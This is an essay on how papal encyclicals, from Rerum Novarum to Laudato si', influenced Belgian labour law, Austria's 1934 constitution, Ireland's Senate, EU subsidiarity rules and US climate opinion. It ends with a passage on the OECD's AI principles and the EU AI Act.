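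Defossez (1972), in *Jeune droite et vieille droite avant le Congrès catholique de 1909*, writes that Catholic congresses directly inspired this legislation. He has a good case, because the Liège congress of 1890 asked for legal personality for unions, and all three Liège congresses, the first in 1886, asked for Sunday rest. But these requests also predated the encyclical. Gérard and Wynants attribute the new laws partly to the presence of Christian democrats in parliament alongside socialists and progressive Liberals.

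The clearest sign of the encyclical's influence is in the dispute over unions. In March 1896 the Belgian bishops sponsored a common programme for Catholics that accepted either joint unions of workers and employers or unions of workers alone, depending on circumstances. This is close to Leo's wording but does not prove his influence, because the Liège congress of 1890 had already recommended workers' associations where joint ones were impossible. But the pope's approval made it much harder for conservatives to condemn workers-only unions as socialist.

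Leo's direct intervention may have mattered as much as the text. Both wings of the party lobbied Rome, and King Leopold II wrote to complain about the democrats. In *Permoti Nos* (1895), Leo XIII publicly told Belgian Catholics to stop blaming each other and unite. Privately, he supported the economic independence of workers' associations and a fair share of places on Catholic electoral lists for each group. According to Defossez, his intervention secured places for democrats in that year's local elections. After the 1896 elections, 14 of the 111 Catholic deputies were democrats of various kinds.

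This help had limits. Charles Woeste, the conservative leader, persuaded friendly bishops to block publication of the private instructions. The democrats also had to give up the idea of an independent party. Adolf Daens, a priest in Aalst whose Christian People's Party had defied the conservatives, ended up in open conflict with his bishop. In 1901 Leo accepted the term "Christian democracy" only on the condition that Catholics strip it of political meaning.

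Belgium would probably have passed labour laws after 1893 without *Rerum Novarum*, because the Catholic party needed workers' votes and its congresses had already drawn up the proposals. The encyclical more plausibly affected who supported the laws. It gave the democrats an authority to cite that conservative Catholics could not openly reject, which helped them stay in the governing party and push for reform from within it.

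The connection in the Netherlands is later and looser. In 1919 Piet Aalberse, a Catholic and the country's first minister of labour, introduced a Labour Act with an eight-hour day. Dutch Catholic workers honoured the encyclical, and the International Institute of Social History's *Catholic Labour Movement* describes a memorial that their organisation produced for the encyclical's fortieth anniversary. Aalberse is an obvious link between the encyclical and the act, but his government had other urgent reasons to legislate. By 1919 the eight-hour day was an international demand, and the new International Labour Organization adopted a convention on it that autumn. The Dutch socialist leader had also called for revolution the year before.

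### Doctrine, church–state conflict and fear of socialism

The best-known scholarly case for the influence of Catholic doctrine is *Social Capitalism* (1995) by the political scientist Kees van Kersbergen, which covers a longer period. He argues that Christian democratic parties built a distinct kind of welfare state in continental Europe. It supports families mainly through cash benefits linked to a breadwinner's job, and leaves much of the administration to bodies outside the state. He traces this model partly to Catholic social teaching, and also stresses that these parties had to reconcile the workers, farmers and employers who voted for them. The Belgian party had the same problem by 1900, when it was courting farmers, shopkeepers and industrial workers.

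Stathis Kalyvas argues in *The Rise of Christian Democracy in Europe* (1996) that doctrine did little to create Catholic parties. According to his *From Pulpit to Party* (1998), the process began when liberal governments attacked the Church's privileges, particularly in education. The Church responded by organising lay Catholics into mass associations, which it kept out of elections. When the liberals escalated their attacks, the Church had those associations support friendly conservative politicians. Electoral success then gave Catholic activists power independent of the bishops, and they formed parties that neither the bishops nor the conservatives had wanted.

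The bishops had good reason to be wary, because a church cannot easily control a party that depends on votes. Ludwig Windthorst, leader of the German Centre Party, once refused to obey the pope on a crucial issue, explaining that his party "subsists simply and solely on the confidence of the people". Belgium also fits the argument, since Catholics there united against a Liberal school law of 1879 well before they agreed on factory policy.

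Van Kersbergen and Kalyvas contradict each other less than they seem to, because Kalyvas explains how the parties began, while van Kersbergen is mostly concerned with what they did in government, especially after 1945. A party that grew out of a quarrel over schools could still turn to Catholic teaching when it needed a labour policy. Kalyvas does undermine the idea that popes gave orders which the parties then turned into law. The Belgian record supports him, since Woeste obstructed Leo's instructions for years and remained a leader of the Catholic party.

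Manow explains differences between European welfare states by the political coalitions that were possible in each country. In southern Europe, he argues, conflict between Church and state had been so bitter that devout farmers could not ally with an anticlerical workers' movement. On this account, religion affected welfare policy by dividing voters, regardless of the encyclicals' content.

*The Myth of Rerum Novarum* makes the strongest claim against the encyclical, arguing that Catholic unions owed it nothing because they arose from a ban on Catholics associating with non-Catholics, and that its drafters had devotional brotherhoods in mind rather than labour unions. The essay is convincing about the drafters' intentions, and the example of the Ghent cotton workers confirms that Catholic unions did not need the encyclical to get started. But Belgian reformers put the text to a use its drafters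 had not intended, citing one short phrase about workers-only associations to defend unions that most of their own party's leaders disliked.

Another explanation, supported by plenty of evidence, is that conservatives passed labour laws because they feared socialism. According to Gérard and Wynants, Belgian Christian democracy took root where Catholics faced serious competition from socialists and Liberals. In 1905 Arthur Verhaegen, the League's second president, won Pius X's approval partly by warning him about the left and pointing to recent Catholic election losses. In Germany, Lohmann had argued in 1886 that insurance alone would not reconcile workers to the state, because they cared more about protection at work.

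Fear of socialism is a better explanation of why governments acted than of which policies they chose. Bismarck feared the socialists as much as anybody, and he responded with social insurance and repression while blocking limits on working hours. Other German leaders tried labour protection laws, then returned to repression in the later 1890s, partly, as Herzig explains, because the new laws had failed to win workers over to the state. Ideas could still influence the choice among these responses. Fear and doctrine also cannot be fully separated, since *Rerum Novarum* was partly a response to socialism.

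No quantitative study seems to have isolated the encyclical's effect on European labour law. Statistical work on Christian democracy usually compares the strength of Catholic parties with social spending after 1945, which tests the parties' influence rather than the encyclical's. The encyclical's own effect would be hard to measure because it reached every Catholic country at about the same time, leaving none for comparison. A historian could compare Belgian districts by how enthusiastically their bishops and newspapers promoted it. But the districts where reformers used it most were often those where the socialists were strongest, so it would still be hard to separate the encyclical's influence from that of the socialists.

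## Quadragesimo Anno, corporatist constitutions and subsidiarity in EU law

On 15 May 1931, the fortieth anniversary of *Rerum Novarum*, Pope Pius XI published *Quadragesimo Anno* ("In the fortieth year"). Two of its ideas later entered law. One was corporatism, the organisation of the economy into self-governing occupational bodies that include both employers and workers. Austria's authoritarian constitution of 1934 and Ireland's democratic one of 1937 both adopted parts of it, though neither country built the economy the pope had described. The other was subsidiarity, the rule that a higher authority should not take over what a lower one can do. It has been in the European Union's treaties since 1993, and national parliaments can now object to EU bills that they think breach it.

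### What Pius XI proposed

In *Quadragesimo Anno* (1931), Pius XI made a single argument for corporatism and subsidiarity. Individualism, he wrote, had destroyed the associations that once stood between the individual and the state, and the state was now "overwhelmed and crushed by almost infinite tasks". He therefore wanted the state to leave lesser matters to lesser bodies and concentrate on what it alone could do. He called this the principle of "subsidiary function", from the Latin for help, because larger bodies should help smaller ones and never absorb them.

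Many of these smaller bodies would have to be rebuilt. Pius thought that the labour market divided people into two hostile armies, and he wanted to group people by industry or profession instead, with owners and workers in the same body. Each body would put its industry's common interests first, but owners and workers could deliberate separately where their interests clashed. He did not explain who would elect these bodies, what powers they would have or how they would deal with a parliament.

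Pius did comment on a working example, unnamed but plainly Fascist Italy. There the state licensed one union for each side of an industry, collected dues from everybody and banned strikes. Pius listed the "obvious advantages", including class peace and the repression of socialist organisations. He then reported that some people feared the state was replacing free activity and pursuing political ends. Oswald von Nell-Breuning, the German Jesuit who drafted most of the encyclical, later said the pope wrote these paragraphs himself.

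Pius conceded that the demands of moderate socialists sometimes came very close to those of Christian reformers, but he ruled that socialism of any kind was incompatible with Catholic teaching.

### Austria's constitution of 1934

Austrian Catholics had been debating corporatism for half a century, and Ignaz Seipel, a priest, had dominated the country's politics in the 1920s. Contemporaries suspected he had influenced the encyclical. The historian Rupert Klieber, in a chapter of Semeraro's *La sollecitudine ecclesiale di Pio XI* (2010), looked for evidence in the Vatican archives and found none. The corporatist passages came from debates among German Catholics. But Austrians took up the text at once, and Seipel spent the last months of his life lecturing on it around the country.

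Engelbert Dollfuss, a former seminarian who became chancellor in 1932, governed with a majority of one. In March 1933 all three presidents of the lower house resigned during a dispute over a vote. Dollfuss declared that parliament had eliminated itself, stopped it from meeting again and ruled by decree under an emergency law from 1917. That September he told a rally in Vienna that he would base the constitution on the corporative forms that *Quadragesimo Anno* "proclaims so beautifully". In February 1934 his government put down a socialist uprising and banned all Social Democratic organisations.

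The new constitution took effect on 1 May, the workers' holiday. According to Austria-Forum's *Maiverfassung 1934*, the government recalled what was left of parliament for one session to approve it. Only 76 of the 165 members took part, and they voted 74 to 2 in favour. The preamble to the *Verfassung 1934* (1934) describes Austria as a Christian, German federal state on a corporative basis. Under Article 32, the occupations were to govern their own affairs under state supervision.

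The Austrian government planned seven occupational corporations but set up only two, for civil servants and for agriculture and forestry. The president was to appoint the members of the main advisory councils, and the executive controlled legislation. The Spectator (1934) remarked that the corporative state "still exists only on paper". Much of it had still not been put into practice when Germany annexed Austria in 1938.

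### Faithful or opportunistic?

Dollfuss may have been sincere. His biographer Gordon Brook-Shepherd, whom Klieber quotes, thought he looked to the Vatican for inspiration rather than to Mussolini. Private correspondence is better evidence of his sincerity than his speeches. President Wilhelm Miklas had sworn to uphold the old constitution and was uneasy about replacing it, so in December 1933 Cardinal Innitzer of Vienna asked Rome for guidance on his behalf. Innitzer wrote that Dollfuss wanted to build Austria on the principles of *Quadragesimo Anno*, and that Miklas doubted whether the methods were right.

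Eugenio Pacelli, the Vatican's secretary of state and later Pope Pius XII, replied to Innitzer that the president's oath to serve the country's good ranked above his oath to the constitution, that further delay would do harm, and that the letter should be destroyed after use. Klieber regards this reply as a significant contribution to the coup. It shows that Pius XI, who issued the encyclical, wanted the change to go ahead. But Pacelli argued from the public good and the interests of the Church, so the reply does not show that Pius XI thought the new constitution matched his teaching.

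Those who consider Dollfuss an opportunist can point to other sources for his plans. A constitutional revision of 1929 had already provided for a corporative chamber, which nobody set up. Dollfuss entrusted the corporations to Odo Neustädter-Stürmer of the Heimwehr, a right-wing paramilitary movement, who had published his own corporatist scheme in 1930. According to the biography *Otto Bauer (1881–1938)*, Dollfuss also committed himself to a corporative constitution in an agreement with Mussolini on 19 August 1933, about three weeks before the Vienna rally. Even Johannes Messner's admiring *Dollfuss* quotes him as saying in May 1933, "Our primary object is to suppress Marxian Socialism."

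His sincerity is a separate question from whether the constitution followed the encyclical. Klieber compares the two on three points and finds that only the rejection of socialism became a reality. The constitution broke with subsidiarity by concentrating power in the government, and its occupational bodies never mattered. He calls the result a chancellor's dictatorship decorated with corporative elements.

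Von Nell-Breuning (1980) goes further in *Katholische Soziallehre »ständestaatlich«?*, arguing that there can be no "Quadragesimo Anno state". He writes that the pope left the form of government open and was proposing to reorganise society and the economy. He does not doubt that the Austrians who drafted the constitution had honest intentions. His reading of the main text is convincing, although he had an obvious interest in separating his own work from a dictatorship. It is less convincing on the Italian passage, where the pope counted the repression of socialist organisations among the system's advantages and so gave Dollfuss something to quote. Others drew the opposite lesson from the encyclical. Early in 1933, the Viennese theologian Michael Pfliegler cited its kinder remarks about moderate socialists as grounds for dialogue between the parties.

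Dollfuss probably believed he was carrying out the pope's programme, but he kept the parts that suited him and his allies and dropped the part that would have limited his power. Austria would probably have had an authoritarian constitution with some corporatist features even without the encyclical, given the Heimwehr, Mussolini and the earlier plans. Pacelli's letter may have had more practical effect, because it addressed the doubts of a man whose office allowed him to obstruct the change.

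The association harmed the Church. Klieber reports that Austria's Protestant parishes gained 55,000 members between 1933 and 1937, an increase of nearly a fifth, as people changed denomination in political protest. A more favourable legacy is harder to establish. Zachar's *Az osztrák hivatásrendi államszervezet és az érdekképviseletek* traces Austria's successful post-war bargaining between employers and employees to the corporatist experiment. But by Zachar's own account, the unions and chambers that did the bargaining were older bodies that the corporations had failed to dismantle.

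### Ireland's vocational Senate

Ireland tried a much milder version. Éamon de Valera, the head of government, had abolished the old Senate in 1936 after it obstructed his bills, and he wanted a weaker one in the new constitution. Jesuits and John Charles McQuaid, a priest who later became Archbishop of Dublin, sent him papal texts and draft articles. Some members of a commission on the second chamber also recommended that senators represent occupations.

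Under Article 18 of Ireland's 1937 constitution, 43 of the 60 senators come from five panels of candidates with knowledge and practical experience of a field: culture and education, agriculture, labour, industry and commerce, or public administration. The prime minister nominates another 11, and university graduates elect six. But by law, members of the lower house and local councillors elect the panel senators, so the parties have always controlled the results. Article 19 allows parliament to let vocational bodies elect some senators directly, but it has never done so.

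In 1939 the Irish government appointed a Commission on Vocational Organisation under Michael Browne, the Bishop of Galway. Its report, completed in 1943, proposed a hierarchy of occupational councils with a national vocational assembly at the top. It also criticised the civil service at length, which antagonised the officials who would have had to carry out its proposals. Seán Lemass, the minister for industry and commerce, dismissed the report in 1945 as a "slovenly document", and the government set it aside.

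Ireland offered nearly ideal conditions for the encyclical, with an overwhelmingly Catholic electorate, a prime minister who consulted priests and a bishop in charge of the inquiry. But ministers, civil servants and parties did not want to give up power to new bodies, as the full scheme would have required. The Senate panels took no power from them. Irish voters narrowly rejected abolishing the Senate in 2013, so the panels have now outlasted Austria's corporations by more than 80 years.

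### Roosevelt quotes the pope

In the United States the encyclical is best known from Roosevelt's *Campaign Address at Detroit, Michigan* (1932). Roosevelt called it "one of the greatest documents of modern times" and read out its attack on the "despotic economic domination" of a few men who controlled other people's investments. He read it between similar statements from a Protestant federation and a rabbi. He was answering the charge of radicalism, and citing the Catholic Church helped because he could describe it as one of the world's great forces of conservatism. He did not mention occupational bodies or subsidiarity.

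The speech shows that Roosevelt, or someone on his staff, knew the encyclical and expected it to appeal to voters, but it is poor evidence that the encyclical shaped the New Deal. In the same speech he traced his commitment to social legislation to his fight for workers' compensation in New York 22 years earlier. The editors of his *Address to the National Conference of Catholic Charities* (1933) treat his use of "social justice" as a borrowing from Catholic teaching, but American progressives were campaigning under that phrase before the First World War.

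The National Industrial Recovery Act of 1933, under which each industry drew up a code on wages, hours and competition, most closely resembles the occupational order the pope had proposed. John A. Ryan, the priest who had helped write Minnesota's minimum wage law, saw it as the beginning of that order. But trade associations had been asking for such codes, and the industrial boards of the First World War were a closer model. Employers also dominated the drafting of the codes. The Supreme Court struck the system down in 1935.

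### How subsidiarity reached the Maastricht Treaty

Corporatism never recovered from its association with dictatorship, but German Catholics continued to support subsidiarity without corporatism. In 1961 West Germany's Christian Democratic government passed welfare laws that gave churches and voluntary charities priority over local authorities in providing many services. These laws were close to what Pius XI had meant by subsidiarity, because they protected associations from the state.

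In European politics, subsidiarity came to have a narrower meaning, the division of powers between levels of government. The European Commission used the term in a 1975 report on European union. The European Parliament put it into a draft treaty in 1984 at the urging of Altiero Spinelli, an Italian federalist and former communist, so by then Catholics were not the only ones using it.

The German federal states, or *Länder*, pressed hardest to make subsidiarity binding. The federal government in Bonn could transfer the states' own powers to the European Community, and the Single European Act of 1986 made the states fear losing control of matters such as education and broadcasting. They could apply pressure through the Bundesrat, the chamber that represents them in federal legislation. In 1987 their premiers made subsidiarity one of their demands for Europe's future. Social Democratic premiers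 wanted it as much as Christian Democrats did, which suggests that the premiers cared more about their states' powers than about papal teaching.

Subsidiarity was familiar doctrine to the Christian democrats who led the German, Dutch, Italian and Belgian governments during the Maastricht negotiations. It also let them argue that the more federal Europe they wanted need not be centralised. Chancellor Helmut Kohl had a more immediate reason to support it, because he needed the *Länder* to accept the treaty.

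Jacques Delors, the president of the Commission, was a French Socialist and a practising Catholic who began in the Christian trade union movement. He met the premiers of the German states in 1988 to calm their fears, and afterwards made subsidiarity a theme of his speeches. He wanted consent for monetary and political union, and he stressed that the principle also obliged a higher authority to act when lower ones could not cope. The British government supported subsidiarity for nearly the opposite reason, hoping that it would limit Brussels' powers, and the term was easy to agree on because it could carry both meanings.

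The Maastricht Treaty, signed in 1992, made subsidiarity binding law. The rule is now in Article 5(3) of the Treaty on European Union. Outside the areas where only the EU can legislate, the EU may act only if member states cannot sufficiently achieve the aim themselves, at national, regional or local level, and the EU can achieve it better because of the scale or effects of the proposed action. Article 5(3) does not mention the families, charities and occupational bodies that concerned Pius XI.

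The evidence for the encyclical's influence on wording is much stronger here than in the minimum wage cases. "Subsidiarity" was an unusual word that Catholic social thought had brought into use, and several of the people who introduced it to European politics had learned it from that tradition. The *Länder* would have demanded some protection for their powers even without the encyclical, but they might have asked for a fixed list of EU powers rather than a test that applies to each new bill.

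### How parliaments object, and how often

For its first 16 years in EU law, subsidiarity gave national parliaments no formal way to object to a bill. The Lisbon Treaty created one in 2009, through a protocol on subsidiarity. The Commission must explain in every bill why EU action is justified and send the text to each national parliament. Parliaments then have eight weeks to send a "reasoned opinion" explaining why they think the bill breaches subsidiarity, as set out for one such bill in the European Commission's *Transmission pursuant to Protocol (No 2)* (2025).

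Each country's parliament has two votes, split between its chambers if it has two. If objections reach a third of the votes, or a quarter for bills on policing and criminal justice, the Commission must review the bill. This is called a "yellow card". The Commission can still keep the bill unchanged if it gives reasons. If objections reach a majority of the votes on a bill under the EU's ordinary legislative procedure, this is an "orange card". If the Commission still keeps the bill, it must justify its decision, and either the member states' governments, by a 55 per cent majority, or the European Parliament, by a majority of votes cast, can stop the bill before considering its merits.

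The European Parliament (2025) counts 577 "subsidiarity checks and reasoned opinions" since 2009, but only three yellow cards and no orange ones. The first yellow card, in 2012, was against a bill on the right to strike. The Commission withdrew the bill but denied that it breached subsidiarity. The second, in 2013, was against a European public prosecutor's office, and the third, in 2016, was against new rules on workers posted abroad. The Commission kept both proposals and both became law, though only some member states joined the prosecutor's office.

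National parliaments also raise few objections in an ordinary year. The European Commission's *Annexes to COM(2024)493* (2024) record that the European Parliament received 34 reasoned opinions in 2022 and 22 in 2023. In 2023 national parliaments also sent the European Parliament 272 contributions that raised no concern about subsidiarity.

The low numbers are partly due to the procedure's design. Eight weeks is a short time to coordinate a third of Europe's parliaments, and most parliamentary majorities are reluctant to embarrass their own ministers. Late in 2024 a conference of parliamentary committees asked for a lower yellow-card threshold, but the Commission opposed this, according to Agence Europe's *Lowering 'yellow card' threshold for national parliaments would require treaty change*. The ECR Group's *Commission must respect limits of EU competences from the outset* welcomes a European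 Parliament report that backs extending the deadline to twelve weeks.

Cards are an incomplete measure of the rule's effect, because the Commission may drop or narrow a proposal before publishing it if it expects objections, and the dropped proposals can't be counted. The courts have added little pressure. In the principle's first three decades as binding law, the EU's Court of Justice annulled no act for breaching it.

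## Laudato si' and climate opinion, bishops and policy

When Pope Francis published *Laudato si'* ("Praise be to you"), his encyclical on the environment, on 18 June 2015, American researchers had already interviewed people about global warming and were ready to interview them again, so they could follow its effects as they happened. Nobody had polled Belgian Catholics before and after *Rerum Novarum*. Concern about the climate rose a little among American Catholics, but three quarters of their bishops never mentioned climate change in their columns for Church newspapers. There is much weaker evidence for admirers' claim that the encyclical also helped bring about the Paris Agreement, the climate treaty that governments adopted in December 2015.

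### What Francis asked for

Francis wrote to "all people of good will" as well as to Catholics, as the Harvard Kennedy School Student Policy Review's *The Cry of the Climate and the Cry of the Poor* notes. He accepted the scientific consensus that human activity is warming the climate and argued that the poor would suffer most. John Paul II had already warned about greenhouse gases in 1990, according to Inside Climate News' *Catholic Bishops in the US Largely Ignore the Pope's Concern*.

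Francis wrote that governments should develop policies so that emissions of carbon dioxide and other pollutants "can be drastically reduced" within a few years. He wanted citizens to press their governments for stricter regulation, and he praised consumer boycotts for forcing businesses to change how they operate. He set no target for emissions, just as Leo XIII gave no figure for wages, and he wrote that on many concrete questions the Church had "no reason to offer a definitive opinion".

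### The Francis Effect

A team led by Edward Maibach surveyed the same Americans before and after the encyclical for George Mason University's *The Francis Effect* (2015). The team questioned 1,263 people from a standing online panel, built to represent American adults, in late February and early March 2015. It went back to them between 30 September and 19 October, just after the pope had visited the United States. The final sample was 905 people, 222 of them Catholic.

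Quartz's *The Pope Francis effect* reported that the share of Catholics who said global warming was happening rose from 64 to 74 per cent, while the share of all Americans rose from 62 to 66 per cent. According to Commonweal, the share of Catholics who were certain of it rose by 13 points to 44 per cent. But Catholics were no more likely than before to think humans were causing it, although Francis had emphasised that point. When the researchers asked directly about the pope's influence, 35 per cent of Catholics said he had affected their views, most of them only "a little".

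That 35 per cent may be too high. In George Mason University's *Climate Change in the American Mind* (2015), a survey of 1,330 adults conducted in the same weeks, only 20 per cent of Catholics said the pope had influenced them. The spring questionnaire had told the panel members that the pope was about to publish an encyclical on global warming, which may have led some of them to follow the news more closely.

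The panel survey also had no comparison group. Brookings' *The Francis effect on the greenhouse effect* cites severe droughts as another reason more Americans came to believe in global warming that year. Drought does not explain why Catholics' views shifted more than other people's, but the sample included only 222 Catholics, so the size of that gap is uncertain.

In *Factual or Moral Persuasion in the United States?*, Schonfeld and Winter-Levy (2020) used the same data to compare Catholics who attended church weekly, and were therefore most likely to hear about the encyclical and take it seriously, with everyone else in the panel. Support for climate action rose more among the churchgoers. They also became more inclined to see global warming as a religious issue, and the doubters among them became more inclined to believe in it, but both results fell just short of conventional statistical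 significance.

Changes in behaviour were harder to find. *Exposure to the Pope's Climate Change Message Activated Convinced Americans* (Myers, Roser-Renouf and colleagues, 2017) used the same panel. The share of people who said they had contacted a government official about global warming in the past year was 9.0 per cent in the spring and 8.8 per cent in the autumn. The share who said they had boycotted a company for opposing climate action rose from 19.6 to 21.9 per cent. Among people who were already worried about the climate, those who had heard more of the pope's message were more likely to reward companies for good conduct, but not significantly more likely to contact officials. The encyclical may have influenced some people's shopping without producing much of the political pressure that Francis wanted. Because the questions covered the previous 12 months, however, the autumn answers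 included several months before the encyclical, which could have hidden a small change.

### A response divided by politics

Li, Hilgard and colleagues (2016), in *Cross-pressuring conservative Catholics?*, reached a less encouraging conclusion. Interviewers telephoned 1,381 people in the week before the encyclical's release and 1,374 in the two weeks after. The researchers compared the 851 people who had heard of the encyclical with the 1,904 who had not.

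Hearing of the encyclical made almost no difference to overall concern about climate change. But liberals who knew about it were more concerned than other liberals, while conservatives who knew about it were less concerned than other conservatives. Catholics divided the same way. Conservative Catholics who had heard of the encyclical also rated the pope as less credible on climate change. Republican politicians had already given them an example to follow. Jeb Bush, a Catholic running for president, said he did not get his economic policy from the pope.

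These differences were small, and the encyclical may not have caused them. People with strong views about the climate probably follow news about it more closely, so they were more likely to have heard of the encyclical. Some of the "aware" group had heard only that it was coming, because they answered before its release. Li and colleagues checked their result with 602 people they had interviewed both before and after the release. The 175 who learned of the encyclical between the two interviews did not become significantly more polarised about climate change. People did again adjust their opinion of the pope's credibility to fit their politics.

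An experiment can avoid the problem of who happens to hear the news, because the researchers choose who sees the message. In May 2016, Jonathon Schuldt's team at Cornell University surveyed 1,212 American adults and showed half of them a photograph of the pope before asking about climate change, according to Pacific Standard's *The Lasting Effects of Pope Francis' Climate Change Edict*. Myers and colleagues cite the experiment as evidence that a moral argument makes people feel more responsible for reducing climate change. But it tested a brief reminder of Francis, not the effect of his encyclical on a country that was already arguing about it.

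The findings of Maibach's team and Li's team are compatible. Maibach's team measured how the same people changed over about seven months, while Li's mostly compared different people within three weeks. Average concern can rise even as opinion divides, if liberals gain more concern than conservatives lose. The timing also differed. In June, conservative commentators were attacking the encyclical, whereas by October Americans had watched the pope tour their country. Li and colleagues suggest that less contentious news coverage could explain the later rise. Landrum and Vasquez (2020), in *Polarized U.S. publics, Pope Francis, and climate change*, reviewed the published research and found strong evidence of the political divide, but only correlational evidence of an overall rise in concern, which was small and possibly temporary.

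Later polls show no sign of a lasting effect specific to Catholics. In 2023, 57 per cent of US Catholics called climate change an extremely or very serious problem, the same share as the general public, according to Pew figures reported by the National Catholic Reporter. Before the encyclical, Catholics had also been about as likely as other Americans to believe in climate change. This comparison would not show an effect that spread evenly through the population. But by March 2024 only a third of US Catholics were familiar with the encyclical, The Japan Times (2025) reports.

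### What the bishops passed on

Most American Catholics did not hear about the encyclical in church. In the panel survey, 56 per cent had come across the pope's views on global warming in the media, and 18 per cent had heard them discussed in church at least a little, according to Religion News Service's *Pope moves the needle on global warming. A little* (2015).

In a 2021 study in Environmental Research Letters, Sabrina Danielsen, Daniel DiLeo and Emily Burke of Creighton University, a Jesuit institution in Nebraska, examined 12,077 columns by 201 Catholic bishops. The columns were written between June 2014 and June 2019 for the official publications of 171 of the 178 US dioceses. Only 93 of them, or 0.8 per cent, mentioned climate change or global warming, according to Religion News Service's *Study* (2021). Those 93 were by 53 bishops; the other 148 never raised the subject in their columns.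 Fifty-six columns described climate change as real, and nine named a particular policy such as the Paris Agreement.

Newswise's *U.S. Bishops Silent on Moral Issue of Climate Change, New Study Finds* counts 211 columns by bishops that refer to the encyclical, of which 59 mention climate change and 59 mention abortion. In the encyclical, Francis mentioned climate change 24 times and abortion once. The bishops were willing to write about politics, but 284 columns discussed the politics of abortion and only 14 the politics of climate change. Belgium's Catholic newspapers had been similarly selective about *Rerum Novarum*.

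The columns are direct evidence that the American bishops did not pass on the pope's message, something historians usually have to infer from later events. The bishops had a duty to teach what the pope taught and a regular place to do it, and researchers could count what they wrote. Their silence also affects how to read the opinion surveys. Many Catholics never got the argument from their own bishop and learned of it from the news, often together with the reactions of politicians they already trusted or disliked. So if opinion barely moved, that does not necessarily mean Catholics heard the pope's argument and rejected it, though that would be the likely explanation if bishops had written about climate change every month.

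A spokeswoman for the US Conference of Catholic Bishops objected that bishops communicate in many ways besides columns, and the conference has supported climate measures. Jose Aguto, who ran the Catholic Climate Covenant, a group that works with the conference, told Inside Climate News that 20 to 30 dioceses were acting on the encyclical, for example by installing solar panels. That is at most about one diocese in six.

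It is less clear why the bishops were silent. Danielsen, DiLeo and Burke found a pattern that fits conservative politics, but they acknowledge that they have not proved politics was the main cause. Disbelief in climate change may not be the whole explanation either. In Sojourners' *Pastors Believe in Climate Change. Why Don't They Preach About It?*, researchers describe their survey of 1,600 American Christian leaders, conducted in 2023 and 2024 and published in 2025. Nearly 90 per cent of the leaders believed that humans were driving climate change, yet many kept quiet about it. But the sample covered many denominations, so it is weak evidence about Catholic bishops.

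### Did the encyclical help produce the Paris Agreement?

Francis certainly meant the encyclical to have an influence. According to the Jesuit magazine America, he later told a group of French environmentalists that he had pushed for publication in June 2015 so that it would affect the Paris talks. Ségolène Royal, France's environment minister at the time, says that she suggested the timing. In Aleteia's *The Pope in Dubai* (2023), she recalls asking him to bring the encyclical forward and hearing him telephone the Vatican on the spot. Both accounts date from years afterwards, and Royal gives herself some of the credit, but the accounts agree about his aim.

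Most of the testimony that Francis succeeded comes from admirers. An activist named Soria, quoted by Terra Daily, said that he made the necessary calls when negotiators were close to losing consensus. Brazil's COP30 Presidency, which ran the 2025 climate talks, said in a tribute after his death that the encyclical had inspired the consensus behind the agreement. Christiana Figueres, the UN's top climate official during the Paris talks, was closer to the negotiations, but the statement Schonfeld and Winter-Levy quote from her is a 2015 prediction that the encyclical would "have a major impact".

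If the calls Soria described made a difference, it was through the pope's diplomacy, which he could have conducted without writing an encyclical. In Belgium and Austria too, private messages from the Vatican may have mattered as much as the published text.

The wording of the Paris Agreement does little to show whether *Laudato Si'* influenced it. In The Japan Times, Soria credits Francis with the inclusion of moral elements missing from early drafts. The preamble refers to "Mother Earth", and *Laudato Si'* opens by quoting a medieval canticle that praises "our Sister, Mother Earth". But the United Nations had already created International Mother Earth Day in 2009, at Bolivia's request.

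The timing is also evidence against a large effect. Governments had agreed in 2011 to conclude a new climate deal by 2015, and the United States and China, the two largest emitters, announced their targets together in November 2014. In the last days of the talks, the remaining disputes were about money for poorer countries and deeper emission cuts, according to the National Catholic Register's *On Climate Change, Pope Francis Builds on His Predecessors' Positions*. The Vatican took part only as an observer. Its delegation based its proposals on the encyclical, New City reports, and religious groups gave the French president a petition with more than 1.8 million signatures. This may have made it harder for reluctant governments to oppose a deal, but countries would probably have reached some agreement without the encyclical.

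### Divestment and Laudate Deum

Catholic institutions own land, buildings and investments, so they could act without waiting for a treaty. Francis urged Catholics to move their money out of fossil fuels, and some institutions did, including 40 that jointly announced in October 2017 that they would divest. When a religious order cites *Laudato si'* in selling its oil shares, that is fairly good evidence that the encyclical affected its decision. But American students had started campaigning for divestment several years before the encyclical, so some orders might have sold anyway. Selling shares to another investor also does not reduce emissions by itself.

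Other commitments were slow to come. In June 2023 Figueres was still urging the American Church to commit to net-zero emissions by 2040, according to the National Catholic Reporter (2023).

That October Francis published a follow-up, *Laudate Deum* ("Praise God"). He wrote that "our responses have not been adequate" and that the world "may be nearing the breaking point" (Holy See Press Office, 2023). Scientific American's *Three Ways Pope Francis Influenced Global Climate Action* reports that he called the Paris conference a "significant moment" but complained that most nations had failed to implement the agreement. His verdict is more credible than the tributes because he had every reason to present his own encyclical as a success. But he was judging the world's response to climate change, which could have been inadequate even if the encyclical had improved it.

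## From OECD, EU and UNESCO principles to AI laws

Governments adopted the AI principles of the OECD and of UNESCO, the UN's education, science and culture agency, and the European Commission appointed the experts who wrote the EU's *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*. All three texts therefore had much closer ties to lawmakers from the start than any encyclical has had. Pope Francis, for example, could only urge governments to act on the climate. The EU's AI Act of 2024 is the best test of the three texts' influence on law, because it took its definition of AI from the OECD and many of its technical requirements from the Ethics Guidelines. But the EU legislated largely for other reasons, and in 2026 it postponed those requirements until December 2027 at the earliest.

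### The OECD's definition of AI

The OECD started work on AI in 2016. More than 50 experts from governments, companies, trade unions, universities and civil society helped to prepare its AI principles, and ministers adopted the final text on 22 May 2019, according to a report on the principles' first five years (OECD, 2024). The text contains five values, such as transparency and accountability, and five recommendations to governments, such as investing in AI research. A month later the leaders of the G20, which also includes China, India and Russia, welcomed principles drawn from it, according to the background note to the OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019). Ministers revised the text in May 2024, after the 2024 report had recommended additions on misinformation, misuse and systems that behave in undesired ways. The OECD's *Evolving with innovation*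 puts the number of endorsing jurisdictions at 47, including the EU.

The OECD concludes that governments are putting the principles into practice. Few countries had a national AI strategy in 2017, but 41 of the 46 countries that adhered to the principles had one by January 2024, and the OECD's database listed 1,020 policy initiatives. However, governments report these initiatives themselves, and the OECD matches them to its own headings. A country that funds AI research therefore counts as following the recommendation to invest in it, even if the recommendation did not influence its decision. Direct acknowledgements are better evidence. Italy, Lithuania, South Korea and Türkiye told the OECD that their national strategies draw on the principles, and the OECD finds them reflected in the British government's own AI principles, though these national strategies and principles are also soft law.

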